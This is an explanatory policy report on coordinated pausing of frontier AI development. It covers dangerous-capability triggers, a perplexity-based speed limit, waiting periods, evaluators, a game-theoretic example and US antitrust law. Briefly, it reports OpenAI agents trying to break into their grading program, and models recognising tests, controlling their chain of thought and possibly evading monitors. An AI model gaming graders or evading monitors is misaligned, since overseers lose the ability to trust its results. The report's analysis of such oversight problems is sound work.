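1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
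4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Coordinated pausing starts only if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and it covers only similar models, whereas a general moratorium would stop all developers from a chosen date. A developer that thinks the danger is far off can therefore join expecting to give up little. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

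Developers have adopted parts of the first two steps, including in policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do. No group of frontier developers has publicly agreed to the third step, and OpenAI's pause in September 2026 did not oblige any rival to stop.

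### What sets off the trigger

The first two steps alone resemble what Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls an if-then commitment. In its general form, which he gives in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. In his main example, X is the ability to coach someone through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y must stop users from getting such help and make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the model. The trigger is the model reaching this "tripwire", so the developer has to act whatever its rivals are doing.

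Testers cannot run the ideal test, which would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they could build the weapon, so most use something much easier, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may still be harmless and may only have memorised similar questions, so easy tests tend to raise false alarms.

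Alarms can also come too late, because testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring out everything a model can do, or because the models may interfere with the test. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, recounts how a group of OpenAI's agents tried in the summer of 2026 to break into the program that was grading them.

Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that developers act when tests show a model is near the tripwire. The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how often developers test them. If a model gains 2 points a month and its developer tests it every three months, it can go 6 points past the tripwire between tests, so the developer should act at least 6 points before it. If progress becomes twice as fast, the buffer has to double or the tests have to be twice as frequent. Developers also need time to prepare the safeguards,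 which makes the necessary buffer larger.

### A limit based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a trigger that does not require anyone to guess which dangerous capability will appear next. Pachocki argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that the three tokens that actually come next in a passage had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. On average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens, so its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they also call the loss:

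log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

Here the log-perplexity is 1.39. A better model that gave the same three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of 2.5 and a log-perplexity of 0.92.

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a later model, at about 0.76, began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they have reached a set milestone in monitoring their models,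 with more limits to follow.

A limit on loss can apply before a dangerous model exists, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities needs a model to test. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could roughly predict what a training run would produce from the resources used, because loss and capability had followed regular patterns as models grew.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

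Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for success. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which *Over eight months of progress in two* describes as a single score built from many tests. The figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report.

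| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar perplexities, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of the progress OpenAI made in those years.

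The second drawback is gaming, because a limit gives companies a reason to make a model look weaker than it is. If a developer made its model less confident, so that every correct token lost 5 per cent of its probability, log-perplexity would rise by about 0.05, say from 0.68 to 0.73. The model's best guesses would stay the same. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy, and that the more accurate model does not always have the lower perplexity.

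Third, a limit on pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in harmful ways. Kaplan notes that Anthropic's larger pretrained models have done better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored 3.19, while the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 (lower is better). But stronger models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, so part of the improvement may not be real.

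Comparing developers is harder still, because their models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,200-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300, but one splits it into 300 tokens and the other into 400. The first has a loss of 1.00 per token and the second 0.75. Taylor and McCoy propose a correction for this in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Another solution is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which gives 0.25 for both. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test data and the same way of splitting text, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. That approach requires a rival to share its test data, and a developer that has the data could train on it.

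Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki had acknowledged, including the gap after pretraining and an unknown floor. Some text is impossible to predict, so loss can never reach zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. Lowering loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but less than a third if it is 0.5. The same limit could therefore be much stricter or looser than intended.

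OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are closer than this exchange may suggest, because OpenAI also wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan would combine a capability index with tests of whether a model can evade its monitors and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. An agreement could take effect when any of these measures passed its limit. A loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 140 would together have caught GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. But each added measure can cause more false alarms, and someone has to keep the tests up to date. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. The later score is close to the highest a model could legitimately reach, since about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors.

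### What developers would stop doing

Alaga and Schuett propose that developers stop training and releasing the failed model and others like it, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing research that could help someone else build one. They are less sure whether developers should stop doing that research. Nobody can withdraw a model whose files are already public, so developers who joined would have to keep their frontier models on their own servers.

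Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as a "similar" model, which could mean similar in size, design, training data or computing power. A developer that wants to carry on can always find some difference between its model and the one that failed.

Anthropic has announced a much narrower restriction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants US law to impose a similar wait on all frontier developers. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, gives its length as 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

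The wait limits how often AI can help improve AI. Even if training took no time, a developer could build at most 26 generations of models a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. A two-week wait makes little difference to a company that takes months to build each generation, but it would matter more if AI cut those months to days. The wait does not limit how much better each model is than the last, and the company can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

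A waiting period starts when a training run ends, so it doesn't need a test for danger. But someone has to decide whether the new model advances the frontier and which research is exempt as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

### Who has to stop

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. Each has a different weakness.

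| Version | Why a developer pauses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer that can bear the criticism carries on |
| Collective agreement | It has agreed with the others to pause under certain conditions | The agreement may break competition law |
| Shared auditor | It has agreed to pause if any model the auditor tests fails | Everyone depends on one auditor's judgement |
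| Legal duty | The law requires it | The law does not reach developers in other countries |

An if-then commitment covers only the developer that makes it. To avoid losing ground, a developer could commit to holding back a model with capability X until safeguards Y are ready, provided that its rivals do the same with theirs. However, one developer will probably reach X first, when its rivals have no such model to hold back, so a condition that they have already held one back could not be met. Requiring only that they have pledged to do so would avoid this problem.

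Under coordinated pausing, when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all developers pause, so a developer just behind the leader stops before its own model becomes dangerous. But none of the scheme's five steps releases the others from their commitment if one developer refuses to pause. They would have to add a clause that releases them or accept the risk of falling behind.

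In September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California who had sponsored AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Their statement, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), requires joint negotiation and independent verification but suggests neither a trigger nor a penalty. The legislators said they did not see the framework as a replacement for laws, but expected AI to move faster than governments could.

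Three days later, Pachocki wrote in an essay that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. That would be close to the voluntary version of coordinated pausing, but without a common trigger.

A law also has to define which developers it covers, for example by the number of arithmetic operations they use to train a model. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it described a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. But most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than that, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most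 of its rivals because it probably trains more efficiently.

### Who judges the result

Developers have a reason to pass their own models and fail their rivals' when judging test results. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey that found little support for letting laboratories examine one another. They suggest a shared auditor, whose contracts would allow it to warn every developer when one model failed. Rivals would then not have to exchange this information directly, which may ease some concerns about competition law.

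Amodei would leave mandatory testing to government agencies or licensed outside bodies. Under his proposal, a law could also block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Freedom Bunker quotes the founder of an AI video company, who objected that Amodei's extensive comments on controlling AI didn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off. The founder also feared that large companies would shape the rules to keep smaller ones out.

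Even an outside judge may not settle whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, a company could dispute whether it had reached a trigger set at 1.5 or 2.5 times. The agreement would have to specify whether the central estimate counts, or whether the developer must show that even the top of the range is below the limit.

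### Checking that developers have stopped

Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could protect whistleblowers, or let an outside body read documents, attend meetings and interview staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to go further by admitting embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. These evaluators could confirm when a training run began and see which model was doing research during a waiting period. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan would also have them verify measurements of unreleased models. This would make a limit on loss harder to game, since an evaluator could measure the model that the company actually uses.

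METR's investigation of Anthropic showed one of the limits of inside access, because Anthropic removed much of the detail from the public report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it leaves rivals who are deciding whether to keep a pause having to trust the evaluator's conclusion. A narrow question, such as whether a company has started a certain training run, would help because the evaluator could answer yes or no without revealing how the company trains its models.

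Evaluators can work only where they are allowed in. Governments could look for developers that don't admit them by tracking chips and electricity, since the largest training runs need a great deal of both. But the New Indian Express article points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. More efficient training methods weaken this kind of monitoring further. If a developer cuts the computation needed to train a model from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, the run may escape notice. Compute monitoring can show which sites deserve an inspection, and evaluators can then find out what the chips are doing.

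### When work can resume

Alaga and Schuett leave open which safety thresholds developers must reach before they resume work. OpenAI thinks the criteria for passing the first capability threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the model. One current way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki gives a successor to this method as an example of the milestone developers would have to reach.

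That milestone may get harder to reach as models improve. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains when asked to. A monitor good enough for today's model may not be good enough for the next, so each limit would need its own test.

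A pause that ends only when researchers solve a problem could last for years, and developers would face growing pressure to declare the problem solved. A pause with a fixed end date is easier to accept but may end before anyone has a solution. Amodei's waiting period is a compromise, with a set length that an agency could extend. Some critics do not want work on the most powerful systems to resume at all. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

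### Four developers and one failed test

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, agree to stop training similar models if any of their models proves able to evade its monitors. A's new model fails a test for this ability, and D doubts the result.

D's doubt may be reasonable. Suppose that one in ten models at this level is dangerous and that the test is right nine times out of ten. Among 100 such models, 9 of the 10 dangerous ones fail, but so do 9 of the 90 harmless ones. A model that fails therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous. If D thinks that only about one such model in 37 is dangerous, it should put the chance at 20 per cent after the same result.

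False alarms would also be common. If each developer tested one harmless model every three months, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 81 per cent. Requiring a model to fail a second, independent test as well would cut this to 15 per cent, but it would also lower the share of dangerous models caught from 90 per cent to 81 per cent.

The developers could use the first test to trigger a short pause and the second to decide whether to extend it. All four would stop for two weeks while an outside evaluator ran the second test. They would resume if A's model passed and stay paused if it failed. The second test has to differ from the first, because a model that had memorised the first test's answers would fail that test again for the same reason.

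D still has to decide whether to stop for those two weeks. Suppose D loses 1 point if it stops. If it carries on while the others stop, it gains a lead worth 3 points, but it also loses 10 points if the danger is real. At a 20 per cent chance of danger, carrying on has an expected value of 3 − 2 = 1 and stopping has a value of −1, so D carries on.

A release clause would let the others resume as soon as D breaks the pause. D would then gain no lead by carrying on, so carrying on would be worth −2 to D and it would prefer to stop. The clause lowers the estimated chance of danger at which D stops from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. If A's model then fails the second test too, D's estimate rises to 69 per cent, and D would stop even without the clause.

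The release clause works only if the other developers can see what D is doing. If D can train in secret for two weeks, it still gets its lead, so the agreement needs an evaluator inside D who can report a breach within days. The clause also fails to restrain a developer that is confident there is no danger. If D put the chance of danger at 5 per cent, it would keep training, which would release the other three from their commitments, and nobody would pause. A forfeit of more than half a point would prevent this.

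If A has fallen behind, it could welcome a failed test that stops its rivals, or even train a model to fail. The second test gives some protection against this, but only if the evaluator chooses it and A doesn't know what it contains. Limiting the pause to similar models also helps, because a weak model's failure then wouldn't stop a much stronger one.

Finally, suppose that a fifth developer, E, is based in another country, is six months behind, and has not joined. A two-week pause would shorten the other four's lead by at most about a thirteenth, but a six-month pause could erase it. The loss may be smaller than that, because followers have less to copy when the leaders stop producing new models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without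 ways of following closely, such as training on the output of American models.

ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink American developers' lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before public release might even widen the lead. But such delays, like Musk's proposal to withhold new capabilities from the public, would not slow the growth of capabilities inside a company.

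## Competition law and agreements to pause

If four American AI developers signed a contract to stop training whenever one of their models failed a test, their customers could sue them under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. The law is meant to make rivals compete to offer more and better products, and a joint pause is an agreement to offer less for a while. The developers' lawyers might therefore advise against signing, even if the engineers had agreed on the trigger, the test and the inspections.

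### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff first has to show an agreement between separate firms. A company that slows down on its own does not violate Section 1, even if its customers are severely harmed.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without hearing any justification. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that these include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Output here includes developing products as well as selling them, so a coordinated pause, in which rivals agree to stop developing and releasing products, looks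 like an output restriction.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases. Private plaintiffs who win receive treble damages, or three times what they lost.

### Two Supreme Court cases

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), two universities challenged their association's limit on how many college football games could be televised. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily treat output limits among competitors as illegal per se, because such limits are so likely to harm competition. It applied the rule of reason to the association instead, because sports teams have to agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, to have anything to sell. The Court still struck down the television limit.

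AI developers could ask for the same exception. Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar arrangement, and they have no experience with pauses of this kind. The comparison with football is weak, though, because an AI company can make and sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

Even under the rule of reason, the developers might not be allowed to defend a pause on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price. It argued that low bids would lead to bad engineering that endangered the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that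 competition was dangerous.

Antitrust experts disagree about how far that decision reaches. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous opinions from several of them. One thought that the engineers' case arguably bars courts and agencies from offsetting harm to competition with safety benefits, and that allowing this would invite similar arguments for many other social goals. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation on safety.

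The main counter-argument is that frontier AI is different in kind. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But unsafe bridges also endanger people who never hired an engineer, and the Court still rejected the engineers' defence. Harm to third parties is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases, so the developers would have to rely on the scale of the danger.

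They could also point out that the engineers' ban covered every project, simple or complicated, while a pause would apply only after a model had failed a test. That would make the pause look better suited to its purpose, but it would not answer the Court's main objection.

### How the risk grows with commitment

Felstead applies the law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

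| Version | What connects the developers | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate voluntary pauses | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Separate contracts with a common auditor | Each promises the auditor to stop if any developer's model fails | Considerable, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| Formal mutual agreement | A contract among the developers | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
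| Compliance with a statute | A legal duty to stop | None under antitrust law |

Rivals may watch one another and choose to behave alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that such parallel behaviour does not by itself show an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm paces for as long as its rival does, without a contract. Two real companies could lawfully follow that rule if each adopted it independently.

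Announcing the rule is riskier, because "we will slow down if you do" sounds like an offer. If a rival publicly accepts, a plaintiff can argue that the exchange was an agreement. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to charges under a separate law that the FTC enforces. In 2010 the truck-rental company U-Haul settled FTC charges that it had invited a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a public call with investors. That case was about prices, and the FTC might treat a safety pledge differently.

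The difference between a unilateral act and an agreement can be small. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a rival close to building AGI and start assisting it. Felstead argues that stopping alone would probably count as a unilateral act. But the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the two companies would then have an agreement.

In the common-auditor version, the developers sign nothing with each other. Felstead thinks a court might still see a joint restraint, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. An independent auditor using objective tests would make the arrangement easier to defend. Having each contract stop only the developer whose own model had failed would remove the link between rivals, but a developer that paused would then have no protection against losing ground to them.

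A statute requiring a pause removes the competition law problem because a company that obeys it is not conspiring. Encouragement from officials protects companies much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government employees had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court said that even tacit approval would not have given them immunity.

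### Effective terms are also evidence

Felstead's central argument is that the terms that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. A reliable pause requires firm commitments, a duty for developers to tell one another about failed tests, verification, and penalties for cheating. In most conspiracy cases, plaintiffs have to piece an agreement together from fragments, but here they could obtain a contract naming the parties, the trigger and the penalty, along with an inspector's reports that everyone had complied.

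A vaguer promise would be safer in court but would give rivals less reason to rely on it. Timing involves the same tradeoff. A shared schedule for OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in autumn 2026 would have been evidence of coordination, while separate dates help each company argue that it acted alone.

Felstead adds that the prospect of years in court could deter companies even if they expected to win. Suppose that joining a pause is worth 5 points to a developer, and that it sees a 20 per cent chance of having to compensate customers for a loss of 10. With treble damages, the expected damages are 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the developer would not join. If it had to pay only the actual loss, the expected damages would be 2 and it would join.

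### The first lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this will make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less. They want treble damages and a court order, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that the order would forbid joint limits on development speed, computing power and release dates but let each company take its own safety measures.

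The plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement "in public", and cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. They treat Amodei's September essay on pacing as the offer and his rivals' supportive replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Stan reports that the plaintiffs use this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If a court accepts that reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask in public whether a pause is legal.

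Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI saw no need to wait for a law from Congress or an antitrust exemption for the companies. The plaintiffs treat this as a decision to go ahead despite the legal risk. But the specific step Altman had promised was to admit outside evaluators, which a company can do alone, so his remark does not show that OpenAI thought a joint pause would be lawful.

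Other statements help the plaintiffs more. Altman also wrote that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This shows that the rivals were in contact, but not that they made a deal about speed. Musk had said that research was unlikely to slow down. The court would have to decide whether these executives made a commitment to one another or only expressed similar opinions.

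### Guidance from the agencies

From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These described "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume a collaboration lawful, for example if the partners had no more than 20 per cent of the market. A joint research project could also qualify if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts that either test would have helped the leading AI developers, since a pause is useful only if most of them join.

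The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new guidance. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked them to cover coordination on standards and safety testing. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies had issued nothing by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, a commentary from that month.

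Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said in September that the government was considering whether to extend its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

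The 2014 cybersecurity guidance covers technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that the guidance is a good template for reporting flaws in AI models but does not settle whether companies may coordinate their pace or release dates. In the coordinated pausing scheme, the guidance could help with the warning that a model has failed a test, but not with the other developers' promise to stop.

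Developers could also send the Justice Department a specific plan and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. According to ProMarket, the department issued several of these letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment and medicines. However, those suppliers wanted to produce more, while the AI developers would be asking to produce less. A favourable letter would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though a judge might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

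### Proposals for an exemption

Only Congress can create a new exemption. Felstead suggests building on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects some joint research. The Act requires courts to judge the research ventures it covers under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss for partners that notify the government in advance. In the earlier numerical example, that limit would be enough to make the developer join.

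The act does not cover agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it would probably protect joint testing but not a joint pause. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes an amendment that would allow a pause in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review.

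The Law Reform Institute has drafted a narrower bill, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, modelled on a 2015 exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Its May 2025 draft would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. That wording clearly covers a warning to rivals, but it less clearly covers a promise to stop training. The bill would also let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. Congress had not enacted an exemption for a slowdown when the subscribers sued in September.

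### Could an exemption shelter collusion?

A pause can be profitable for reasons unrelated to safety. Training a new model is expensive, and companies do it partly to keep customers from leaving for a competitor's better model. If all the leading developers stop at once, each saves that money and can keep selling its existing models with less fear of losing customers. Companies that wanted only to protect their profits might therefore sign the same agreement as companies that feared a disaster.

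FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest companies from newcomers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objected to letting a few powerful companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

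AI developers could do the same with a shared test. Suppose the largest companies require every new model to pass an evaluation that costs $50 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5 per cent of its revenue on the test, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend half.

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Joe Biden, thinks no exemption is necessary. Mondaq quotes him as saying that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products and that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. His argument is convincing for joint testing and warnings about attacks, but less convincing for a pause, because a developer may make its own model safe and still be unable to stop its rivals from releasing dangerous ones.

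Felstead does not want a general exemption either, and accepts that a narrow one would need conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. An independent body could decide when a pause starts and ends, so that the companies could not extend it for profit. The exemption could also require them to show that they had moved the money and computing power they saved into safety work, which companies interested only in profit would be reluctant to do.
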